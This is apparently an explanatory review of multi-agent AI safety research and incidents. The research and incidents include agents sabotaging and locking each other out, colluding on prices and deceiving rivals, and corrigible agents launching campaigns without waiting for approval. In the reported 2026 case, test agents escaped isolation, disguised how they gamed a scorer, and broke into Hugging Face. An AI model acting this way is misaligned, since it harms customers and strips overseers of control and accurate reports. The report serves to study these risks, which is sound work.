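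Models also share mistakes outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on a second set of questions, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so some agreement above the random rate is to be expected. These percentages also don't measure how often two models are wrong on the same question.

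These results support Ross and colleagues' claim that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, but not their claim that the provider is irrelevant. On the larger set of models, Kim and colleagues found that sharing a provider raised agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a basic design raised it by about 8. Ross and colleagues have little evidence against a provider effect, because their appendix lists eight models, two from each of four providers, and any seven of them contain only three pairs with the same provider. Using models from several providers probably does reduce the correlation between their mistakes, though by less than one might expect.

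Kim and colleagues also simulated how mixing models would affect job applicants. They had 20 models rate 60 résumés, and each simulated employer interviewed the top quarter. When every employer used the same model for the same job description, 75% of applicants got no interview anywhere. When 20 employers each used a model chosen at random, this fell to about 20%. If the employers had picked applicants at random, it would have been 0.3%. Some applicants rejected everywhere may have been unsuitable, so correlated error may not explain the whole difference between 20% and 0.3%.

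A mixed fleet can also be less accurate. In a related simulation of employers competing for applicants, Kim and colleagues found that employers hired the best people when they used the latest models, even though those models were more correlated than a random selection of models. A company that added a much weaker model for variety might have frequent small failures instead of a rare disaster.

Testing cannot confirm that extremely reliable systems fail independently. Butler and Finelli made this point about separately written programs in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. For example, if two models each fail once in a million tasks and their failures are independent, they will fail together once in a trillion tasks. By the rule of three, a tester would need to run about three trillion paired tasks without a joint failure to support that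 figure.

### What mixing models leaves in place

Different models can still fail together because they share the same surroundings. Ross and colleagues divide the non-corrective part of an action into a component shared within a model family, a component shared by all agents because of their surroundings, and variation specific to one agent. Suppose these account for 30%, 20% and 50% of the variance. Two agents would then have a correlation of 0.5 if they came from the same family and 0.2 if they came from different families. Using many families instead of one would raise the limit on the effective number of agents from two to at most five.

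The simulated traders had this problem because they all started with the same cash and holdings, so they reached their limits at about the same time. The telephone company would have it even if its agents ran on ten different models, if they all read the same badly worded help page.

Nagaraj and Lee describe how agents that share no model or tool can also fail together because they respond to each other. In their example, each agent adds to its own harm a fraction of the average harm that the others do. The fraction is 0.1 on calm days and 0.6 on stressful ones, so average harm across the whole fleet rises from 0.167 to 0.375 on stressful days. Mixing models can't remove that rise. Splitting the agents into separate groups that face unrelated conditions would reduce it, but only slowly.

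It is still unknown whether real agents follow each other more under stress. Nagaraj and Lee call the idea that they do a conjecture, and the closest evidence they discuss is mildly reassuring. In a 2025 experiment by Hansen and Lee, language models acted on their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for financial professionals. However, models instructed to maximize profit followed the crowd somewhat more.

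A cheaper precaution is to release an update to part of a fleet first, which Nagaraj and Lee recommend because agents that haven't received the update can't fail from it. The telephone company could do the same with help pages. If 50 of its 1,000 agents read the new wording a day before the others, the company would probably notice the mistaken £40 refunds while only those 50 were paying them.

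## What happens when instances share a codebase, a market or a queue?

Agents that share an environment can do harm together even if each behaves acceptably. Suppose the telephone company's 1,000 agents book engineers' visits from one calendar. Customers often change their minds about the date, so each agent holds two appointments per customer and releases one the day before. A tester watching a single agent would probably find this considerate. But when all 1,000 agents do it, unneeded bookings fill half the calendar, and people without a working telephone wait longer for an engineer.

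A property composes if a group has it whenever every member has it. Harmlessness doesn't compose in the calendar example. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that many properties that matter for safety don't compose, and gives a real case. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude in an espionage campaign. They had Claude split the work into harmless-looking tasks and gave these to other instances, which therefore had little reason to refuse.

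Composition can fail because an agent behaves differently when others are present, or because the agents' actions do harm only in combination, as in the calendar example. If neither applies, for instance because the agents serve separate customers from separate accounts, testing one agent is enough to estimate the average harm.

### Corrigible agents that stop waiting for approval

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that a group of corrigible agents can be incorrigible. It builds on *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), in which an agent can act at once, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. The person knows how good the action would be, while the agent has only an estimate. In this game, an agent is corrigible if it expects waiting to turn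 out at least as well as either alternative.

Waiting is useful because the person can stop a harmful action, but it has a cost if the person sometimes chooses badly. When the agent's estimate follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the agent waits if

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

where β measures how erratically the person chooses. An agent that is very sure of the answer, or that has little faith in the person's judgement, stops waiting.

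In the main example, two agents each control one advertising campaign, and one marketing manager oversees both. With σ and β both equal to 1, an agent waits if its estimate is between −0.5 and 0.5. Each agent values its own campaign at 0.48 and the other's at −0.48, so each would wait if it were alone. If both campaigns run, they split one budget 40/60, and the result is 0.4 times the value of the first plus 0.6 times the value of the second. The first agent then expects these payoffs:

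| First agent's choice | Other agent launches | Other agent waits | Other agent scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch without asking | −0.10 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Wait for the manager | −0.18 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Scrap the campaign | −0.48 | 0.01 | 0 |

A test of the first agent alone covers only the right-hand column, where waiting is best. In the other two columns, launching is best. The second agent would wait if the first waited, but it can work out that the first will launch, so it does better by launching too. Both campaigns then start without anyone asking the manager.

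The agents stop waiting because each expects the other's campaign to lose money if it runs alone. If the first agent waits while the second launches, the manager might leave only the second campaign running. The first agent can prevent this by launching too.

Agrawal and colleagues also show when corrigibility does compose. This depends on how much the first agent's action adds to the result once the other has acted. If u₁ and u₂ are the values of the two campaigns and the joint result is u₁ + u₂, the first agent adds u₁, exactly as it would alone. Corrigible agents therefore stay corrigible however many there are. With the shared budget, the first agent adds 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂. Its estimate of this has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32, so the limit for waiting falls to 0.16 and the agent no longer waits.

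This proves that the failure is possible but doesn't show how often it happens. The two agents start at the very edge of corrigibility, know each other's beliefs and cannot communicate. If the manager always chose the best option, waiting would never be worse than acting. Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure under many other ways of combining payoffs, but a language model may not decide by comparing expected payoffs.

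Communication might help in some cases. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two countries whose AI systems detect the same cyber threat. Each country gets 6 if both systems wait for human approval and 3 if both act at once. If one system waits while the other acts, the country whose system waited gets 2. Each system should therefore wait if it trusts the other to wait, and act if it doesn't.

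### Incompatible instructions in one codebase

Anthropic tested real models in a similar conflict in August 2026. Three instances of a single Claude model each had to rewrite the server side of the same software service in a different programming language. At first, none knew that the others existed. Each episode lasted up to four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model.

Instances of every model soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other out of the machine, repeatedly shut down each other's programs, and disguised their own programs as another agent's. Anthropic describes some of the code they wrote as self-replicating malware.

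An episode ended by force if one agent shut the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, or by truce if all three agreed on a settlement. Some episodes never settled. Mythos 5 was the best at making peace, with 98% of its episodes ending in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or stayed unsettled. In many of the episodes that ended in a truce, the agents apologized, removed their sabotage and asked a person to decide.

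The 98% figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was, because it reflects only how each episode ended. In some episodes, one agent locked the others out and later restored their access and agreed to a truce. On a live service, customers might have lost access before the truce.

A truce can also override what the users wanted. In several episodes with Mythos 5, the agents held a contest to see which language produced the fastest program. In one, the agent assigned to Rust looked for performance measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their own users' instructions, a choice that belonged to the users.

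A tester who ran any of these agents alone would have seen an ordinary programming job. A smaller test could reveal some of the same aggression, such as running one agent against a simple script that keeps undoing its work. That test would reveal little about truces, since a script can't negotiate.

### Flooding a queue

Agents can also make a shared resource useless without being hostile. In another experiment, Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

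A program that sends 30 requests a second would need about 22 hours to send 2.4 million, but 30 such programs would need only about 45 minutes. Each agent also has a reason to send requests this quickly, because an agent that asks once a minute will hardly ever get a place if the others ask 30 times a second.

The 117 accepted jobs are hard to interpret because Anthropic gives figures for only one run, and a slow system might not have accepted many more jobs from polite agents. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on rules, but says this would depend on their instructions and willingness to cooperate. An ordinary limit on requests per agent would probably be more dependable, because it works whether or not the agents cooperate.

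### Price-fixing in a simulated market

Price-fixing needs at least two sellers, so a test of a single agent can't show it. Anthropic looked for it in a Bertrand pricing game, where sellers of the same product compete on price and, in theory, undercut each other until the price is close to cost. Each of the three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price of 10 and was told to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

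Even without direct messages, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices alone are weak evidence of it, because sellers with identical costs would also end up at the same price, just above 10, if they competed fiercely. The evidence would be much stronger if Anthropic had reported how far above 10 the matched prices stayed.

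In the best-known market test, Andon Labs' Vending-Bench Arena, several AI agents run competing vending machines. Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, built it as an extension of a single-agent test. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes that earlier test, in which the agent runs a machine for a simulated year. Its work includes ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in Arena's July 2026 round, the machines stood on a busy street in San Francisco and the agents could email each other under pseudonyms.

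The competitors were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of how the collusion began. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, which made it the cheapest seller on the street and reduced its margin from 65 cents to 64.

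According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, Andon Labs counted 11 broken agreements by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3. Opus 5 abandoned one deal with Kimi K3 and didn't tell it for a week, while both rivals went on undercutting it. Opus 5 also started a wholesale business that nobody had asked for, and offered its rivals bulk discounts if they let it set their retail prices.

A count of broken agreements is a poor measure of safety here, because an agent that kept every price-fixing agreement would have had a perfect record and done more harm to customers. Andon Labs' results are more useful as a record of the kinds of behavior that competition produces. A test of one agent could also catch some of that behavior. For example, Opus 5 falsely told suppliers that it had better offers from their competitors, which an agent can do even when it has no rivals.

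Anthropic's own tests were more favourable. Five days before Andon Labs published its results, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models, according to TechFeed. Both findings could be correct, since Anthropic's figure came from standard audits, while Andon Labs had the model compete for money.

### Teams with a common goal

The agents in these experiments had competing interests, but teams that share a goal can also behave worse than one agent. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with "AI organizations", groups of agents that have different roles, talk to each other and pursue one goal.

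In ten of the 12 tasks, a simulated consultancy had to write a business plan, in situations based on real cases brought by US regulators. In one, the client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, which Countrywide Financial had allegedly achieved through discriminatory lending. The other two tasks went to a software team. One was to build a news recommender from a collection that included misinformation, and the other was to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

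An AI grader scored each business plan for commercial value and for "ethics", meaning compliance with Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models. For the software, the ethics score depended on how much misinformation the recommender selected or how many sepsis cases the treatment program missed.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the organizations did better commercially but worse ethically than single agents. The single agents' plans scored 2.92 points higher for ethics on a scale of 1 to 7. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points after the researchers removed all refusals, so refusals explain only about 22% of it.

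Human raters, who did not know whether a plan came from one agent or a group, also rated the single agents' plans as more ethical. On a scale of 0 to 1, those plans averaged 0.72, compared with 0.38 for the organizations' plans. The raters were not ethicists and agreed only moderately with the AI grader about individual plans, but the gap was too large to be an accident of the grading.

The transcripts suggest two explanations. Managers divided the work into narrow tasks, and an agent that only had to forecast revenue or search the web rarely considered whether the plan was right, while a single agent working on the whole problem always did. Agents who objected also had little influence, because their colleagues ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. Reviewers on the software teams tended to approve whatever passed the existing tests. In one run, a reviewer approved another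 agent's method that maximized misinformation, even though the reviewer had written a more balanced method itself.

Changing how the agents were organized made little difference. Shen and colleagues tried 90 designs with 3 to 16 agents and various hierarchies, roles and lines of communication.

Changing the model had a much larger effect. With the later Opus 4.5, the ethics gap on the 0-to-1 scale shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 for the consultancy and from 0.15 to 0.01 for the sepsis program, but stayed at 0.14 for the news recommender. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed little or no gap. This is weak evidence that OpenAI's models work well in groups, because GPT-4.1 scored poorly for ethics even alone, and GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format. The study shows that a model can behave well alone and worse in a team, but developers can't assume that current models have the same gap.

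### Bad information and unshared facts

Agents working in a team also have to decide which reports to believe. Anthropic tested this by having one agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted "scouts", one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle catch the liar by comparing them, but nobody warned it that any scout might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose well about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

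This experiment used only one instance of the model, because the scouts followed a script. Single-model testing can therefore measure how easily an agent believes a lying colleague, provided the tester supplies the colleague.

A second experiment tested whether agents could pool what they knew. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also had facts of its own, and together these showed that the other option was better. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Anthropic ran 400 episodes for each model. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents gave the better option a majority in about 85% of episodes, compared with 17–36% for the other models and 31% expected from random voting.

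The two failures need opposite remedies. An agent that is more suspicious of its colleagues would be harder to deceive, but also more likely to dismiss the one colleague who has the decisive fact.

Sometimes a group fails without any false information to detect. In an experiment from *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026), agents had to arrange a meeting for the people they represented. The researchers replaced one honest agent with a staller that answered promptly but always had an excuse. The meeting often slipped past the requested week because the instructions did not specify how many people had to attend or who could postpone it. The honest agents reasonably tried to include everyone, and a clearer rule would probably have helped more than better agents.

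### Are groups more capable?

A group may also be able to do things that one agent can't, which is a separate question from whether it behaves well. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instruction to look for security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own machine, but they shared a forum and could check each other's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. For comparison, other agents independently searched assigned parts of the code.

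Using the model Mythos Preview, the coordinating agents found 266 vulnerabilities and the independent ones found 21. But the coordinating agents processed about 27 million tokens (pieces of text a model reads or writes), while the independent ones processed 6.5 million. About half of the coordinating agents' findings were outside the core code that the independent agents were limited to. That leaves roughly 130 findings in the core code, or about five per million tokens, compared with about three for the independent agents. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on this measure, which seems fair, because a count of only 21 could easily have been several higher or lower by chance.

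Coordination did change what the agents found. The coordinated agents built their own tools and specialized in particular kinds of flaw, and only 12 vulnerabilities appeared on both lists. The independent agents found nine that the much larger coordinated search had missed, so a company securing its code has a reason to use both methods.

Anderson argues that coordination would help more in a real attack than in this search. Many agents working at once can do more before the defenders respond, and one agent can ask another to look for the specific weakness that would complete an attack. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because the agents only had to find flaws that were each worth reporting on their own.

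Agents in larger groups can also interfere with each other's work. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, respectively, but completed few because the changes often conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents completed most of theirs, largely because each agent worked on its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared work and still completed a high proportion of their changes. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

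### Do artificial settings exaggerate the problem?

Many of these experiments put copies of one model into situations that a sensible manager would avoid, such as having three agents rewrite one program in three languages without knowing about each other. Agents in ordinary use should also be less alike than these copies. The failure rates are therefore probably much higher than they would be in a well-run business.

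These situations are less far-fetched than they look. Anthropic based the rewriting conflict on something it had seen in real deployment, and two departments of a large company could easily give agents conflicting instructions by accident. Mixing models from different developers doesn't remove the problem either. The July round of Vending-Bench Arena used models from three developers and still produced price-fixing and betrayal.

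A more serious difficulty is that the vending test was a simulation. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) cautions that the results don't prove the model would act the same way in a live business. A model that suspects it is in a game may play more ruthlessly than it would with real customers, much as people do. According to TechFeed, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson replies that nobody has established that models can tell a simulation from reality as reliably as people can tell a video game from real life. The test could also understate the risk, because a model that suspects a safety test may behave better than usual.

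Newer models often do better, as Mythos 5 did in the rewriting conflict, but the improvement is uneven. Earlier Claude models lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in Vending-Bench Arena. Anthropic blamed training in running businesses and resisting hostile agents, and left that training out for Opus 4.8. Anderson writes that the misconduct then disappeared. But Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model still joined price cartels, though less than its predecessors did, and that it also made less money.

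The next model reversed some of that progress. When Fable 5 competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in June, it was the only one to propose fixing prices, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. It also planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so it could dictate that competitor's prices. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs.

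## How does bad behaviour spread from one instance to another?

Bad behaviour can spread through messages between agents, through a shared environment, or through imitation. Suppose one of the telephone company's agents wrongly concludes that customers who mention a late bill are usually lying. It might send other agents a warning, or add the warning to a help page they all read. It might also tell nobody and start refusing refunds, and other agents might copy it after seeing the refusals in the customer records.

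A bad help page affects only the agents that read it. If 1,000 agents read the page and 4% act on it, 40 agents make the mistake, but none of them learned it from another agent. Messages between agents can spread a mistake much further, because each agent that believes one can persuade others. A shared environment has the same effect if agents can both read and write to it. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, from collusion.wiki, documents about 18,000 posts on a little-used German-language wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were supposed to read the internet without writing to it, but they used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions.

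Imitation may depend on how many others already behave badly. An agent that sees one refused refund might not be influenced, but if it sees 50, it could take refusing refunds to be company policy. According to Anderson, some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) points to a similar effect in game theory, citing a 1993 proof by Ellison that when players interact mainly with their neighbours, a strategy that is safer for each player but worse for the group can spread through a network very quickly.

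### When does an outbreak grow?

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of further instances to which one affected instance passes a behaviour. If an affected instance has c contacts, and each contact has a chance p of passing the behaviour on, then

R = c × p

Suppose an agent starts adding a false fraud warning to every customer record it opens, and each agent that reads its warnings has a 4% chance of picking up the habit. If 20 agents read them, R is 20 × 0.04 = 0.8. The first agent affects 0.8 others on average, those affect another 0.64, and so on. The average size of an outbreak, including the first agent, is

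1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5

If 30 agents read the warnings, R is 1.2, so each generation of affected agents is on average 20% larger than the one before. Many outbreaks still die out because the first few agents happen to influence nobody. Let q be the chance that an outbreak dies out, which requires every chain started by the first agent to die out as well. If the number of agents that each one affects follows a Poisson distribution, a standard choice when there are many contacts and each has a small chance of success, then

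q = e^(−R(1 − q))

When R is 1.2, q is about 0.69, so there is a 31% chance of a large outbreak. In a fleet of 1,000, such an outbreak would reach roughly 310 agents before too few unaffected ones remained to sustain it.

In both cases an agent picks up the habit from 4% of contacts, so a test of a single agent would give the same result. The company could go from outbreaks averaging five agents to a serious risk of one reaching 310 just by letting agents read more of each other's notes.

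The model assumes that agents meet at random, but in real fleets some agents are read by many others and some by hardly any. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) found in simulations that false statements from central agents spread faster and reached more of the network, while those from peripheral agents often stayed contained. Outbreaks with the same average R can therefore be harmless or serious, depending on where they start.

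The model also assumes that all agents are equally susceptible. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agent security research, describes simulations in which news was more likely to spread when agents had extraverted and open personalities. Finally, the model assumes that no agent recovers before it has made all its contacts. If the company wiped each agent's memory halfway through its 30 contacts, R would fall from 1.2 to 0.6.

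### Spread through persuasion

Researchers have studied self-spreading messages since at least 2024. According to *LLM agents security duality*, Lee and Tiwari showed that year that a compromised agent would copy a malicious prompt and pass it to connected agents. Another team used images to spread a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to ignore its safety training. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) points out that in several early attacks, a shared memory stored incoming text word for word, so the attacker didn't need to persuade any agent to copy it.

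Papadopoulos and colleagues studied persuasion. They use the term "mind virus" for an idea or goal that leads agents to pass it on once they adopt it. They used an automated search to look for versions that spread well, so their infection rates apply to unusually infectious messages.

In one experiment, six agents worked on a shared coding project for 30 turns each. One of them had instructions to spread an ideology and could only send messages. The ideologies included concern for whales, concern for AI welfare, and the supremacy of one country or of AI. An AI judge then read each agent's memory file and counted the agent as infected only if the file clearly advocated the ideology.

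The harmless ideologies spread widely. AI supremacy spread among agents built on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those built on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Gemini agents that adopted the ideology often created files to preserve it, and in one trial out of 20 they also probed the network around their machine. Few agents adopted any ideology when the first agent could message only one colleague, because that colleague then had to persuade the others.

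A second experiment tested longer chains. Agents met in pairs and lost their conversations after each session, so a message could persist only in the files they kept. The messages asked agents to do something, such as advertise a cryptocurrency or delete a user's files, and then to pass the request on.

The first agent in the chain infected the next one 61% of the time. Most infected agents copied the message into their standing instructions, which load at the start of every session, and these infected 55% of the agents they met. Those that saved the message elsewhere infected only 17%, mostly because they didn't try to spread it in the next session. The average, weighted by how common each kind was, is about 50%, so an outbreak would grow if each infected agent met more than two others.

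These conditions made spreading unusually easy, because the agents had little else to do and could rewrite their own standing instructions. When the researchers gave them coding tasks, infected agents often got distracted and didn't pass the message on. The same search failed to produce a message that spread well on a copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where unrelated posts diluted the message and agents were more suspicious. On the real Moltbook, the researchers found several attempts to start such an outbreak but no evidence of a very successful one.

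Susceptibility also varied between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. When its own instructions contained the message, it deleted those instructions and warned the other agent. GPT-5.4 resisted AI supremacy in the coding project but was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5 in the chains. A developer therefore can't assume that a more capable model is safer, or that a model that resists one message will resist another.

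A short warning about self-spreading ideas stopped all infection in the chains, even after the researchers searched again for messages that could get past it. Some agents that received the warning persuaded infected agents to remove the message. The simple branching model leaves out this kind of recovery.

An outbreak can shrink even if some agents are unprotected. If a share v of the fleet is immune, R is multiplied by 1 − v. In the example with 30 contacts, making just over a sixth of the agents immune would bring R below 1. But if each agent had 20 contacts and each contact had a 50% chance of infection, R would be 10, and more than 90% of agents would need to be immune. The trade-off between suspicion and teamwork applies here too. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues studied it in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, using simulations where an attacker controls one member of a group.

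Papadopoulos and colleagues consider mind viruses a real but limited risk that is fairly easy to defend against at present. Anderson suggests that their results may also show how hard it is to simulate ideas that would spread among real agents. This seems fair, because another AI model wrote the messages, and many of them had a mystical tone that would look odd in a workplace. An unsafe shortcut might spread simply because it helped agents finish their work, and a warning about self-spreading ideas might do little to stop it.

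An idea can also change as it spreads. In one chain, a message about American dominance turned into a concern for the stability of the Linux system the agents ran on. Weakened ideologies of this kind spread as well as intact ones, so a tester who looked only for the original belief might wrongly conclude that the spread had stopped.

### Spread without a visible message

A warning is less likely to help if the agent can't recognize what is influencing it. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of influence using odd associations in language models. For example, a model told to love a particular number may become more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal.

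The researchers tried all 1,000 three-digit numbers on small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and picked those with the strongest effects. They told the first agent in a chain of six to favour one of these numbers and spread that preference. They ran 20 conversations for each number and, after each conversation, asked every agent for its favourite animal 200 times. They discarded the less than 1% of conversations that mentioned the target animal.

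All six Qwen agents named lions more often than the model normally did, but the effect shrank with each step along the chain. One biased agent could also make later agents less truthful on 684 questions about common misconceptions.

Conversations about ten randomly chosen numbers also made the agents name lions more often, so only the additional effect of the selected numbers is evidence of transmission through the hidden association. Each agent passed its messages to just one new agent, so the experiment can show how an effect fades but not whether it would reach a growing number of agents in a larger network.

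The associations differ between models, so an agent built on another model might learn to prefer the number without becoming biased towards lions. Mixing models would therefore probably help more here than it does with mistakes that many models share.

### Pressure from a group

In trials reported in November 2026, the company AE Studio tested whether a group could persuade an agent to break its instructions. According to TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts*, nine coding agents had to repair a faulty pricing service while guarding a secret token, which works like a password. A forum with 24 other agents offered the solution, but newcomers first had to post their token and run an untrusted script.

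Across 181 trials, the agents posted the token 15% of the time and ran the script 24% of the time. On an ordinary forum, the figures were 2% and 0%. When the researchers told agents that another agent would replace them if they failed, 34% ran the script, compared with 19% without the threat.

The nine agents ran on different models. GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 trials, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 leaked much of the secret material. The comparison is incomplete because content filters cut short the trials of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5, according to Head Topics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests*. In another 49 runs, the researchers didn't mention the forum. The agent still opened it in 80% of these runs, but only three agents posted the token and five ran the script.

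These results are good evidence that some agents give up secrets in exchange for help, but weaker evidence that the size of the group matters. A single agent making the same demands might have been just as persuasive, and AE Studio could check this by replacing the 24 agents with one. The trials measured only whether an agent gave in. To estimate R, a tester would also have to measure whether that agent then recruited others.

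TechRadar reports that only eight of the 43 agents that gave up the token told their users without prompting, but all 43 admitted it when asked directly. (15% of 181 trials is only about 27, so the 43 presumably include agents from other trials.) A company that suspects bad behaviour is spreading could therefore start by asking its agents, though they might be less honest about other kinds of misconduct.

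### Transmission or a common cause?

Suppose the telephone company finds 40 agents adding false fraud warnings. The agents may have copied one another, or they may all have misread the same help page. Rewriting the page might do little if the agents copied one another, and separating them would do little if they all misread the page.

Similar wording is weak evidence of copying because instances of one model often choose the same words independently, as Anthropic's agents did when they named their branches. A tester can get better evidence by putting a harmless random string in the first agent's warnings. If the string appears in another agent's warnings, it almost certainly came from the first agent, directly or through others. An agent that rewords the warning may drop the string, so this method gives only a minimum count of the agents that copied it.

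The order of events also helps distinguish a shared bad page from transmission between agents. A bad page affects agents after they read it, whether or not they have had contact with each other. Transmission follows contact with an affected agent, and it should also reach agents whose only contact was with one that the first agent had affected. The company can check this only if it records what each agent read and when.

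Even a perfect record can mislead if agents choose their own contacts. Anderson notes that the OpenAI agents that found their hidden message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may not have caused their later cheating. A tester can avoid this problem by choosing at random which fleet runs include a misbehaving agent. The other runs should include an agent that sends as many messages about something harmless, like the random numbers in Weckbecker and colleagues' experiment. If false warnings are equally common in both sets of runs, the misbehaving agent probably didn't cause them.

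The tester also needs a precise estimate of p, because a small error can reverse the forecast. If 8 of 200 exposed agents pick up a habit, the observed rate is 4%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to nearly 8%. With 30 contacts per agent, R could then be as low as 0.6 or as high as 2.3. Even if 50 trials produce no transmissions, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 6% for p, which rules out a growing outbreak only if each affected agent has fewer than about 17 contacts. To rule one out with 30 contacts per agent, the tester would need about 90 trials with no transmissions.

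## What did the 2026 Hugging Face incident show about testing agents one by one?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents as separate test runs and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a shared channel, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 joined the attack.

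The two main accounts are a technical report by OpenAI and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The independent investigation describes what the researchers found when OpenAI let them examine the agents' messages and the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked.

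The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. The agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a secret piece of data called a flag.

### From a missing file to Hugging Face

The first signs appeared two months earlier, during training. On 12 May, an agent needed a file it could not reach and guessed that another agent might have it. It asked for the file in a note left on an internal service that supplied software packages to many agents. Other agents found such notes and added their own.

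An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the service as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the run could continue. A week later, heavy traffic from the agents took the service offline. Rebuilding it erased the messages. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July.

By the next afternoon, agents were leaving messages again. The main board began that night, when one agent asked for help with a task it had concluded was impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

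The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and could have received full marks by submitting these flags. But the research paper on ExploitGym had led them to believe that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days looking for ways to disguise how they had obtained the flags, although OpenAI's version did not check this. The mistake probably started because the agents had read the same paper. Messages helped to spread it, since the agent that had founded the board passed the belief on to a newcomer as fact.

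That newcomer arrived about ten hours after the first message. It had the same task as the founder but a much larger budget, so it could work much longer before its run ended. The founder gave it a file of notes, and it became the board's main coordinator, sending hundreds of assignments to other agents. Nine of the 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work that originated with the newcomer.

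On 10 July, an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. Early the next day, the same agent found a way to read private data from the company's servers, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. That afternoon, another agent ran its own commands on the servers. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one part of the system to controlling several groups of machines. They also downloaded four private collections of source code.

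When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours. Over 90% of them took part, although some may have done so only briefly. These participants made up at least 480 of the roughly 700 attackers.

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including some of the attack's most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The investigators think something outside the agents' control ended their runs, but they don't know what. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the attack three days later. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own tests until 20 July.

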